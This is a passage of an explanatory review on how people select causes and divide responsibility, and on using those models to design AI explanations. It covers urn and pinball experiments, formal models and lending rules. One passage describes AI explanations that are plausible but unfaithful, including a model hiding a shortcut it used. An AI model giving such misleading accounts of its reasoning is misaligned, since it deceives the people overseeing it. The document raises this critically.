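# Human causal-selection and responsibility-attribution models as design targets for AI explanations

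## What is causal selection, and why would an AI explanation need it?

Causal selection is picking one or a few of an event's many causes and calling them "the cause". In the usual example, lightning strikes a dead tree, the wood is dry, the air contains oxygen, and the forest burns. The fire needed all three conditions, but people explain it by naming the lightning. Psychologists have built formal models that predict such choices, and some AI researchers want AI systems to choose causes in the same way when they explain a decision or an event.

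Knowing how fires work is not enough to single out one factor as the cause. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, imagine a rational agent who has a complete causal model of the fire but no intuition that the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. Oxygen is a standing condition, a factor the outcome needed but that is nearly always present. Some people may not count it as a cause at all. The philosopher Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, cites experiments in which people denied that an always-present factor was a cause, so he uses dry leaves rather than oxygen as his example of an overlooked cause.

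### Contribution, selection and blame

What contributed to an event, which contributor people name, and who is responsible or to blame are separate questions that are easily confused. Lightning, dry wood and oxygen can all contribute to a forest fire, while the colour of the trees and the day of the week do not. Quillien and Lucas treat causal selection as the step that comes after separating the contributors from everything else.

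For a long time philosophers thought that only sorting causes from non-causes deserved a theory, not selecting among the causes. David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination" by which people promote one cause above the rest. Woodward answers that the discrimination follows regular patterns and often serves a purpose. Some psychologists doubt that sorting and selecting are separate steps. They think a single process rates every factor: zero for the colour of a camper's shirt, a little for the oxygen, a lot for the match. Woodward offers a counterexample in which two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. In experiments with simulated collisions, people gave the object that arrived first the top rating and the other one zero, however common each kind of event was. In selection cases,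 ratings fall in between and do shift with how common the events are. This is decent evidence for two kinds of judgment, though the collision experiments were still unpublished when Woodward described them.

Naming a cause is close to assigning responsibility, but the two differ, since lightning can be the cause of a fire that is nobody's fault. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Either rain or the neighbour's watering would have saved them. Some philosophers say that the weather killed the flowers and the neighbour's neglect did not; others disagree. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that two people can agree on everything that would have happened and still name different causes, because they start from different ideas of what is normal. They regard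 the pattern of what depends on what as objective, once someone has chosen suitable variables, but they see naming "the" cause as an after-the-fact attribution of responsibility. If they are right, a system that names a person's action as the cause has already partly blamed that person.

### Counterfactuals and the but-for test

A structural causal model specifies precisely what depends on what. It consists of variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version of the fire, *L* is 1 if lightning strikes, *M* is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and *F* is 1 if the forest burns. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, the equation is *F* = min(*L*, *M*) and the structure is conjunctive, meaning that the outcome needs all the candidate causes. If either is enough, the equation is *F* = max(*L*, *M*) and the structure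 is disjunctive.

The equations run one way, like assignments in a computer program. The values of *L* and *M* determine *F*, but a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike. The model has no variables for dryness and oxygen, which the equation assumes as background conditions. It also has no variable for an unattended campfire, so it can never identify one as the cause. Whoever chose the variables has therefore already done some of the causal selection.

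A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. To compute one, a modeller replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates whatever depends on it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a sprinkler that puts out a small fire in a barn. To work out whether the barn would have burned down if the sprinkler had failed, the modeller keeps the fire and turns off the sprinkler. Someone who saw an idle sprinkler might conclude that no fire had started, but that inference doesn't apply here, because the modeller turned the sprinkler off.

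Lawyers use a simple counterfactual called the but-for test, under which *C* caused *E* if, but for *C*, *E* would not have happened. The test works in the conjunctive fire. Setting *L* to 0 gives min(0, 1) = 0, so there is no fire and the lightning counts as a cause, as does the match by the same reasoning. In the disjunctive fire, removing only the lightning or only the match gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the forest still burns. Neither passes, so by this test the fire has no cause.

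The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by applying it under changed circumstances. If the match had not fallen, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. Without restrictions, however, this method would also count Billy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking, because his rock would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) therefore lets the modeller hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Holding actual facts fixed never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so his does not count. A drawback of the stricter rule is that in the disjunctive fire, the lightning and the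 match now form a cause only together, and each is just part of it.

None of this ranks the causes. In the original fire, the lightning and the dry wood pass the but-for test equally well. They differ in normality, which is how far an event fits what usually happens (a statistical norm) or what ought to happen (a prescriptive norm). Lightning is rare, while dry wood is common in summer. Woodward gives a prescriptive example in which office staff may take pens from a secretary's desk but faculty may not. A staff member and a faculty member each take a pen, leaving the secretary unable to write down an important message. People rate the faculty member's action as more of a cause. In disjunctive structures, people instead favour the more normal cause. Formal models of selection are meant to produce both patterns from one calculation.

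Which cause people select depends on the question as well as the event. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the social science of explanation, Miller (2017) calls the alternative implied by a "why" question the foil. Different foils can lead to different true explanations of the same fire. If someone asks why a forest burned this week rather than last week, the answer is the lightning. If they ask why it burned rather than the damp forest across the river, where lightning also struck, the answer is that its wood was dry.

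### Why an automated explanation has to leave things out

Many components inside a large AI system contribute to each output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, traces how a language model produces a single output and represents the process as a graph. The nodes are mostly features, roughly the recognisable concepts active inside the model, and the edges are the effects of one node on another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers consider too much to interpret at once. The algorithm also selects nodes by their influence on the output, whereas people don't select causes by influence alone. They say that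 lightning caused a forest fire, not oxygen, although the fire needed both.

Miller argues that extracting and displaying a causal chain is not an explanation, since most lay users could not interpret it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) similarly held that merely handing over an algorithm does not explain an automated decision concisely and intelligibly enough. The court added that it might be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual.

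US lenders have had to select reasons for years, because they must state the principal reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It allows more than one method for choosing them. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

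Those two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of residence and 10 for savings. People who barely passed average 20 for residence and 25 for savings, so the applicant is further behind them on savings. The averages for all applicants are 35 and 30, so the applicant is further behind that group on residence. The comparison group works like a foil, and both methods resemble the human preference for abnormal causes because both select whatever sets the applicant apart from a typical case.

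Some recipients need more than a short list of reasons. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 the state will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct errors. A customer looking for a wrong entry wants the whole file, while one deciding what to do next probably wants two or three reasons. More generally, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) ties a factor's relevance to the recipient's interests and expectations as well as to its statistical weight.

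An explanation can leave out some causes without becoming less useful. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) uses the example of the claim that eating less beef helps the climate. Most people would accept methane from cattle as the reason, and no one would expect to hear about the electricity that runs the cattle fences. But land use and deforestation are also substantial causes, so giving only methane as the reason means choosing to leave them out.

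The quality of a selected explanation depends on both plausibility and faithfulness, and an explanation can have one without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The credit rules favor faithfulness over plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

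Faithfulness is also the harder of the two to check. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them, but they can measure faithfulness only through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Human judgments as a design target

A design target is something developers build a system to match or score it against. Human judgments about causes can be a target in three ways: as the rule a system uses to choose causes, as the benchmark for its explanations, and as a model of how listeners will interpret them. Proposals do not always specify which, and the risks differ for each use.

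Miller and colleagues, in *Explainable AI* (2017), recommend that when a causal chain has more than a handful of causes, a system select among them as people do, either to simplify its explanation or to decide what comes first. People prefer causes close to the outcome, but they will trace the chain further back if it leads to a human action or an abnormal event. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) gives a shorter list of human criteria: abnormality, relevance and simplicity. Miller and colleagues accept that some models may be simple enough to need no selection, and that a good picture might show many causes at once.

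When human choices serve as a benchmark, the system may choose its causes by any method, and evaluators measure how closely its choices match people's. Researchers often score plausibility this way, as Jacovi and Goldberg describe in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by comparing the words a model highlights as its reasons with the words human annotators highlighted. But the annotators marked what their own reasons would have been, so a model that reached the right answer through a shortcut scores higher if it hides the shortcut than if it reports it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

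The listener model describes what people infer from an explanation. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of a flatmate, Suzy, who must pass both physiology and anatomy to get into medical school. She is good at one subject and bad at the other, but you have forgotten which. She tells you she got in because she passed anatomy. Most listeners infer that anatomy was her weak subject, because speakers tend to name the abnormal cause when an outcome requires both causes. In two experiments, Kirfel and colleagues found that people who knew the causal structure could infer from an explanation how normal the named cause was, and that people who knew how normal it was could infer the structure.

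How people select causes matters even to a developer who doesn't want to use human selection as a rule or a benchmark. Suppose a lending system always names the factor with the greatest weight in its formula, and it correctly tells an applicant that this factor was income. If the applicant interprets this as they would a person's explanation, they may well conclude that their income was unusually low, when in fact it was ordinary and another factor was unusual.

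### Explaining itself and explaining the world

An AI system can explain an event in the world, such as why a forest burned, or its own behaviour, such as why it had rated that forest as high risk. Faithfulness, in the sense above, applies to the second kind of explanation, which has to describe the system's own computation accurately. An explanation of the fire is accurate if it correctly describes why the forest burned, regardless of how the system produced the explanation.

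*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) shows that an explanation can be faithful to an AI model's prediction but useless as advice (XAI means explainable AI). In its example, a bank grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. A machine-learning model trained on past cases might predict that customers with a box will get a loan, because everyone with a box got one. "Because you have a safety deposit box" could then faithfully explain the model's prediction, but renting a box would not help a customer get a loan. Saving 45,001 would be enough, whatever the customer's income, because five times that sum exceeds the threshold.

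Even a correct account of the world can mislead someone who acts on it. Beckers gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of 50,000, an initial deposit of 25,000 and savings of 40,000. The total comes to 250,000, and the bank approves the loan. If the applicant is told only that their income and deposit are sufficient, they might spend 20,000 of the savings before applying. The total would then drop to 150,000, and the bank would refuse. Beckers wants the explanation to include which variables the applicant must not change.

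Psychologists have studied causal selection almost entirely through events in the world, and Woodward remarks that the experiments use rather simple everyday ones. People have a fair idea of how often lightning strikes, but hardly anyone knows what is usual inside a lending model, let alone a language model. A developer who wants a system to explain itself by naming its abnormal causes must therefore first decide what counts as normal inside it. Does an AI system that picks causes and divides responsibility as people do give its users explanations that they can learn from, act on and use to oversee it? Or does it carry human biases into oversight and leave out the factor most needed by the overseer, the person who must decide whether to trust, correct or stop the system?

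## How do people choose one cause among many?

In 2008 Knobe and Fraser published the office-pen story that Woodward cites, and much of the later research grew out of it. People saw Professor Smith, who was not allowed to take a pen, as more of a cause than the administrative assistant, who was allowed to. Knobe and Fraser concluded from this that moral judgments help to produce causal judgments.

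Both groups in the story usually take pens, so the professor's act was not unusual, but a single story still leaves room for other explanations. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes further checks. When researchers changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, people were less inclined to say that Professor Smith had caused the problem. Another team wrote a version in which the two kinds of norm conflicted. The assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were forbidden to take them but always did. People still tended to name the professor as the cause. In a study of abortion and euthanasia, people with opposite moral views gave opposite causal judgments about those who had carried them out.

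Statistical norms have a similar effect, as in the example of the lightning and the oxygen. When an outcome needs two causes, people rate a cause higher if it is abnormal. Psychologists call this general pattern abnormal inflation.

### The pattern reverses when either cause is enough

The normality of one cause also affects how people rate the other. In an experiment that Icard and colleagues recount, a player called Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough. Alex gets heads and a 12. The total had to exceed 2 in one version (a probability of 35 in 36) and 11 in the other (1 in 36). People rated the coin flip as less of a cause when the dice were unlikely to roll high enough, even though the chance of heads was the same in both versions. This effect, called supersession, disappeared when the rules let Alex win with either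 the coin or the dice.

Icard and colleagues' model, described below, accounted for these results and also implied that people should rate an abnormal cause lower than a normal one in a disjunctive structure. Nobody had reported this effect before. Icard and colleagues named it abnormal deflation and tested for it in two experiments, each with 480 participants recruited from an online labour market. Each participant read one short story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a particular cause had brought about the outcome.

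The first experiment used prescriptive norms. In one of its four stories, Suzy and Billy are in a room with a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to be there. Depending on the version, Billy is either supposed to be there or specifically not supposed to be, and the detector goes off either when it senses two people or when it senses at least one. The other stories involved a bridge collapse, deleted computer files and a car with a flat battery. The second experiment replaced the prescriptive norms with likely and unlikely events. The researchers excluded people who failed questions about the story, leaving 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

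| Candidate cause | Mean rating when both causes were needed | Mean rating when either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Followed the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

Both experiments showed the reversal. Deflation was the weaker effect. It lowered ratings by a little under one point for either kind of norm, whereas breaking a rule raised them by more than two points when both causes were needed. The second experiment excluded 110 of its 480 recruits for failing the comprehension questions, so some of the stories were evidently hard to follow.

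The reversal is hard to reconcile with one popular explanation of the pen result, that people want to blame the rule-breaker and adjust their causal judgment to fit. A rule-breaker is no less blameworthy when another person's action would have been enough to produce the outcome, yet in that case people rate the rule-breaker as less of a cause than someone who kept the rule. Blame may still play some part. In the conjunctive version of the battery story, where the outcome was good, breaking a rule raised causal ratings by less than it did elsewhere, and Icard and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result. But a theory of causal selection has to explain why people rate the same wrong act as more of a cause in one structure and less of a cause in the other, whether or not the influence of norms is an error.

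### The necessity and sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues' model combines two tests that people might apply to a cause, necessity and sufficiency, and normality determines how much each one counts. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it (the but-for test). It is sufficient, in their sense, if the outcome would still have followed had the background been somewhat different.

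Here *C* is the candidate cause, *A* is the other cause and *E* is the outcome. In the model, a person first imagines a case in which *C* either happens or does not. The chance of imagining that it happens, *P*(*C*), is called a sampling propensity. It is higher if *C* is common and if *C* is what ought to happen, so people are more likely to imagine a permitted act than a forbidden one.

If *C* is absent from the imagined case, the model applies the necessity test. It takes the actual situation, removes *C*, leaves *A* as it was, and scores 1 if the outcome disappears. If *C* is present, the model applies the sufficiency test: it keeps *C*, draws the other cause afresh according to its own propensity, and scores 1 if the outcome occurs. Over many repetitions, the average score settles at

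strength of *C* = (1 − *P*(*C*)) × necessity + *P*(*C*) × sufficiency.

In a conjunctive structure where both causes occurred, removing *C* always removes the outcome, so its necessity is 1. *C* produces the outcome only when *A* also occurs, so its sufficiency is *P*(*A*). The strength of *C* is therefore 1 − *P*(*C*) + *P*(*C*)*P*(*A*), which falls as *C* becomes more normal (abnormal inflation) and rises as *A* becomes more normal (supersession). In a disjunctive structure, *A* still produces the outcome when *C* is removed, so the necessity of *C* is 0. Adding *C* always produces the outcome, so its sufficiency is 1. The strength of *C* is therefore *P*(*C*), which rises as *C* becomes more normal (abnormal deflation), and the normality of *A* should make no difference.

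The 2017 version has no adjustable parameter tying imagined cases to the actual one. The link to what happened comes from the necessity test, which changes only the candidate cause. Quillien and Lucas later added such a parameter to compare this model with their own. Icard and colleagues tested the pattern of ratings that the formula implies, but did not test whether people mentally go through these steps.

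### The counterfactual effect size model

Quillien and Lucas defend a model that generates many alternative versions of the event and measures how strongly the cause and the outcome are correlated across them. It does not test separately for necessity and sufficiency.

The sampling step comes from earlier work by Lucas and Kemp on how people answer "what if" questions. Imagined cases tend to be likely ones, but they also tend to resemble what happened. For each cause separately, the model copies the actual value with probability *s* and otherwise draws a new value according to how probable it was beforehand. The sampling propensity of a value *x* is therefore

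*SP*(*X* = *x*) = *s* × δ(*x*) + (1 − *s*) × *P*(*x*),

where δ(*x*) is 1 if *x* is what actually happened and 0 if it is not. The parameter *s* is called stability. At 0 the model ignores what happened, and at 1 it can imagine nothing else. Quillien and Lucas found that 0.73 best fitted the ratings in their experiments.

The next step is to work out the outcome in every imagined case and calculate an effect size. This is the average change in the outcome when someone intervenes on the cause, multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the outcome. If no third factor influences both cause and outcome, it equals the ordinary correlation between them. Oxygen scores low because it is present in nearly every imagined forest, whether or not the forest burns, while lightning scores high because both lightning and fire are usually absent.

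### A worked example

Suppose a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. In the first box, 8 in 10 balls are coloured, and in the second, 2 in 10 are. The player draws a coloured ball from each box and wins. Which draw caused the win?

In the conjunctive version, a win requires two coloured balls. Suppose *s* is 0. In 100 imagined rounds, the player gets two coloured balls, and so wins, 16 times. The player gets a coloured ball from the first box only 64 times, from the second box only 4 times, and from neither 16 times. A coloured ball from the first box appears in 80 rounds, 16 of them wins, so it raises the chance of winning from 0 to 0.2. One from the second box appears in 20 rounds, 16 of them wins, so it raises the chance from 0 to 0.8.

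The model converts these differences into correlations by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of the draw and dividing by the standard deviation of the win. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.4 for each draw and about 0.367 for the win. The likely draw scores 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.367, or about 0.22. The unlikely draw scores 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.367, or about 0.87, so the model selects it as the cause.

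In the disjunctive version, one coloured ball is enough, so the player wins 84 rounds in 100. Without a coloured ball from the first box, the player wins 4 rounds in 20, so drawing one there raises the chance of winning from 0.2 to 1. Without a coloured ball from the second box, the player still wins 64 rounds in 80, so drawing one there raises the chance from 0.8 to 1. The two differences are now swapped and the standard deviations are unchanged, so the likely draw scores 0.87 and the unlikely one 0.22.

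Both draws succeeded, so when *s* is 0.73 the model copies each success 73% of the time. The propensity becomes 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.946 for the likely draw and 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.784 for the unlikely one. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the likely draw and 0.89 for the unlikely one when both are needed, and 0.45 and 0.21 when either is enough. The draws rank the same way as before in each structure, but their values no longer swap between structures. That swap depended on 0.8 and 0.2 adding up to 1, and the new propensities don't because copying raises both.

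The table also includes the necessity and sufficiency model, first with the prior probabilities alone and then with the stability of 0.15 that Quillien and Lucas fitted for it.

| Structure | Draw | Effect size, *s* = 0 | Effect size, *s* = 0.73 | Necessity and sufficiency, *s* = 0 | Necessity and sufficiency, *s* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Likely | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
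| Both needed | Unlikely | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Either enough | Likely | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Either enough | Unlikely | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The order of the scores matters, but their absolute values mean little, since nobody claims that a score of 0.45 corresponds to a particular point on a rating scale. The order is the same in every column, so an experimenter who only checks which of two causes people prefer cannot tell the models apart.

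The two scores differ in how they respond to the probability of the other cause. If the second box in the disjunctive game also held 8 coloured balls in 10, the effect size score for the first draw would fall from 0.87 to 0.41 (with *s* at 0), while its necessity and sufficiency score would stay at 0.80. The early experiments favoured the necessity and sufficiency score, because they found no supersession in disjunctive cases. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, then varied the probabilities in finer steps and found several patterns that existing theories did not describe well. The effect size model predicts one of these patterns. In disjunctive cases, Quillien and Lucas report, people gave a likely event its highest ratings when the alternative was unlikely.

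### Experiments that separate the models

Quillien and Lucas first reanalysed nine existing studies, including one on how much each state Joe Biden won had caused his 2020 election victory. The effect size model fitted all nine well, but the necessity and sufficiency model also did well, as did the effect size model with *s* set to 0. Most of the studies had only two causes, so Quillien and Lucas designed games with three or more.

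In the simplest experiment, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and needs at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player gets four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity and sufficiency model therefore predicts that people will prefer the likely draws as causes. The 37 participants preferred the unlikely draws, rating them 6.45 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.35 for the likely ones.

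A three-urn game tested stability as well. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5%, 50% and 95%, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. In one experiment the player drew three. The effect size model gives the middle urn the highest score because the 5% draw usually fails and the 95% draw usually succeeds, so the result usually depends on the middle draw. At *s* = 0.73, the scores are about 0.46 for the middle urn, 0.33 for the 5% urn and 0.19 for the 95% urn. People's mean ratings followed the same order, at 6.52, 5.52 and 5.12, although the difference between the 5% and 95% urns was not statistically reliable. The necessity and sufficiency model gives the highest score to the 95% urn, which had the lowest mean rating.

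In a companion experiment, the player drew a black ball from the 95% urn and won with the other two. People gave 7.65 to the 5% urn and 6.36 to the middle one. If they had imagined cases from the prior probabilities alone, the black ball would not have mattered, and the middle urn would still have come out far ahead. Stability explains the switch, because an imagined round that stays close to the real one usually has a black ball from the 95% urn. The player then needs both other draws to win, and the 5% draw is the less likely of the two. The model's scores are about 0.66 for the 5% urn and 0.47 for the middle one.

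Both experiments used the same urns and rules, and only the outcome of one draw differed, yet people chose a different cause in each. This is the best evidence that people compare an event with nearby alternatives, and not just with the average case. A system that explains itself by naming whatever was statistically unusual may therefore not name the cause that people would choose.

Another experiment used video clips of a game like pinball, in which a flipper at the top sends a ball to one of two lower flippers. People rated the top flipper as more of a cause when the lower flipper that the ball never reached was pointing away from the target, so that the ball would have missed if it had gone that way (7.11 against 4.95). The unreached flipper's general tendency to point at the target also had a tiny effect, with ratings of 5.91 when it usually did and 6.10 when it usually did not.

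The effect size model predicted people's average ratings better than the necessity and sufficiency model in two of three comparisons. Its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.99 across the pair of three-urn experiments, against 0.67 for the necessity and sufficiency model, and at 0.91 against 0.81 for the pinball game. But in a game where the player needed one orange ball and at least one purple ball, the correlation was 0.98 for the necessity and sufficiency model and only 0.80 for the effect size model. Both models ordered the draws correctly within each condition, but only the necessity and sufficiency model also ordered them correctly across conditions. With *s* at 0, the effect size model's correlation was at most 0.30 in all three comparisons.

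These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only five or eight averages and Quillien and Lucas chose *s* to fit the same data. The reversals are stronger evidence, because Quillien and Lucas preregistered those predictions and no value of *s* would have made the necessity and sufficiency model rank the middle urn first.

A newer experiment raises doubts about treating stability as a constant. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, repeated the three-urn game with 356 participants and again found that people rated the middle urn highest. This time the best-fitting stability was 0.89 for the effect size model and 0.71 for the necessity and sufficiency model, far from 0.15. The fitting method was not identical, but a developer who copied 0.73 into a system would be using a value fitted to only three sets of games.

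Konuk and colleagues also had people rate pairs of draws as causes. People rated the pair from the middle and 95% urns highest, even though they rated the 95% draw on its own no higher than the 5% one, so they cannot have been adding up their ratings of the separate draws. Both models predict this preference if they treat the pair as one event that happens only when both draws succeed. The two individually strongest causes may therefore differ from the pair that people find the best explanation. In a further experiment, some judgments about pairs, particularly for negative outcomes, fitted neither model without an additional assumption about how people group causes.

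Neither model has a rule for turning a prescriptive norm into a number, so users have to guess the probability of a forbidden act. They also have to decide which alternatives to consider. Quillien and Lucas point out that the plants in a flat would have survived if the Pope had watered them, but nobody imagines that when asked why they died. Most tests of the models used yes-or-no events that directly affected the outcome. The models remain largely untested on causal chains and on quantities such as temperature, which matters for systems such as the driving explainer that has already adopted the effect size model.

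### Physical events and events still to come

When objects collide, a list of causes and their probabilities leaves out most of what people can see. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes a model that works more like a physics engine in a computer game. When ball A hits ball B and B goes through a gate, the model tests whether A caused this by removing A from the scene and simulating where B would have gone. It adds small random disturbances to B's path to represent people's uncertainty about that path. If B misses the gate in three out of four simulations, the model's confidence that A was the cause is 75%.

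Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 18 such clips to two groups. One group judged whether B would have missed without A, and the other judged whether A had caused B to go in. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.96. In an eye-tracking study, people who had to judge causation often looked along the path B would have taken without A. About a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision ended near that path, compared with 8% among people who only judged where B went. These eye movements are closer to direct evidence of counterfactual thinking than anything in the urn games.

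People consider more than whether the outcome would have changed. If ball A hits a stationary ball B, and B then knocks a third ball through the gate, people give B some responsibility even when they believe the third ball would have gone in without B. Gerstenberg's model therefore also accounts for whether a slight change to a ball would have altered exactly how the outcome came about.

People can also disregard something that made a difference to the outcome. In the example from *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way. The spill would not have happened if either Mike or Peter had been absent, but most people consider Mike more of a cause than Peter. Quillien and Lucas think their model can explain this, because actions like Peter's correlate only weakly with spills across imagined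 cases.

Norms also affect judgments about outcomes that have not happened yet. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) showed 275 people videos of balls, a paddle and a forked tube, and stopped each video before the ball reached its goal. They had first told viewers either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it did. Viewers then chose what "will cause the ball to reach the goal". In all three videos, viewers chose a factor more often when it broke a rule, though the effect was much larger in some videos than in others. No person was involved, and nothing had happened yet that anyone could be blamed for. People may therefore expect an AI system that warns of a coming failure to name the same kind of cause as one that explains a failure afterwards.

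### When people have to infer the cause

In all the experiments above, people knew or could see what had happened. Outside the laboratory, they often have to work out some of the causes before choosing one. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley studied both tasks together with 284 participants.

In one story, a contestant on a cookery show can make a main course and a dessert. In the disjunctive version, the contestant passes if they finish at least one dish that the judges like. In the conjunctive version, the contestant has to finish both dishes and the judges have to like both. Participants learned how often each of these events usually happened, which dishes the contestant had finished this time, and whether the contestant had passed, but not what the judges had thought of the food. They then picked one statement as the explanation,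 for example that the contestant finished the dessert or that the dessert impressed the judges. Each participant did this for 12 combinations of events.

Participants chose an unobserved event 61.2% of the time, though four of the six possible answers concerned unobserved events. But they seldom chose answers that could not have contributed to the outcome, and the answers that could have were split evenly overall between observed and unobserved events. Participants also cited unobserved events more often than predicted by a model that combined the effect size calculation with inference about what had probably happened.

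That combined model fitted the choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74. A simpler version fitted better, at 0.78. It left out the effect size calculation and selected among the contributing causes only by how likely they were to have occurred. Removing the inference and keeping the effect size calculation made the fit worse. But people still selected by normality when the contestant had finished both dishes and passed, tending to prefer the rarer of the two observed events. The effect size model captured that preference, but it overweighted observed causes and made many wrong predictions about cases where the contestant failed.

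This is a more serious problem for the effect size model as a design target than its failure in one urn game, because a system that explains a failed loan payment or a crashed server will often have to infer part of what happened. Droop and colleagues suggest that people cite the inferred cause to save the listener from working it out. They have not tested that idea, but it would explain the cookery show result. A viewer who watched the contestant finish both dishes learns nothing from being told that the dishes were finished, and may well want to know what the judges thought of the dessert.

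## How do people divide responsibility among several agents?

When several people contribute to an outcome, observers usually judge the degree to which each is responsible, rather than only naming one as the cause. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. Any one of the three wounds would have killed him, so none of the shots passes the but-for test, just as neither the lightning nor the match does in the disjunctive fire.

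### Counting the changes

In 2004 Halpern and another computer scientist, Hana Chockler, proposed a measure that most later models build on. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on what the agent did. Psychologists call this score pivotality, because it expresses how close the agent's action came to making the difference. An agent whose action was decisive as things stood scores 1. An agent who was not a cause at all scores 0. Each marksman scores 1/3, since the other two would have had to hold their fire before his shot decided anything.

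Chockler and Halpern give the example of a committee of 11 people choosing between two candidates. If candidate A wins 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each of them has responsibility 1. If A wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could reverse the result, so *k* is 5 and each of the 11 has responsibility 1/6. By the same count, each winning voter in an 8–3 result has responsibility 1/3.

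The total of these scores varies, from 6 in the narrow win to a little under 2 in the unanimous one. Lagnado and colleagues point out that the law works in a similar way, since courts do not shorten a murder sentence when there were several murderers.

The measure did fairly well in early tests with team games. In one, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure, and people gave a player less responsibility the more teammates' results would have had to change to make that player pivotal. The same pattern could appear if people just split the blame among everyone who failed, so the researchers devised a game with uneven rules. To win, players C and D must both succeed, along with at least one of A and B. Suppose three players fail, including A. If C succeeds, only D's result has to change before A becomes pivotal, so A scores 1/2. If B succeeds, B would have to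 fail and both C and D succeed, so A scores 1/4. Splitting the blame three ways would give A the same amount in both cases, but people blamed A more when C had succeeded, as the measure predicts.

The triangle game also exposed a weakness. Under one rule, every player's estimate had to fall within 2 of the right answer. People blamed a player who missed by 4 more than one who missed by 3, although both had failed the test. A modeller could account for this by counting points instead of players, but then the score would depend on what the modeller chose to count as one change.

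### How much depended on the agent beforehand

Suppose any one witness could stop an attack on a stranger, and nobody does. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each witness a responsibility score of 1, whether there is one witness or ten, because each could have changed the outcome. But people feel less responsible for helping when others who could also help are present.

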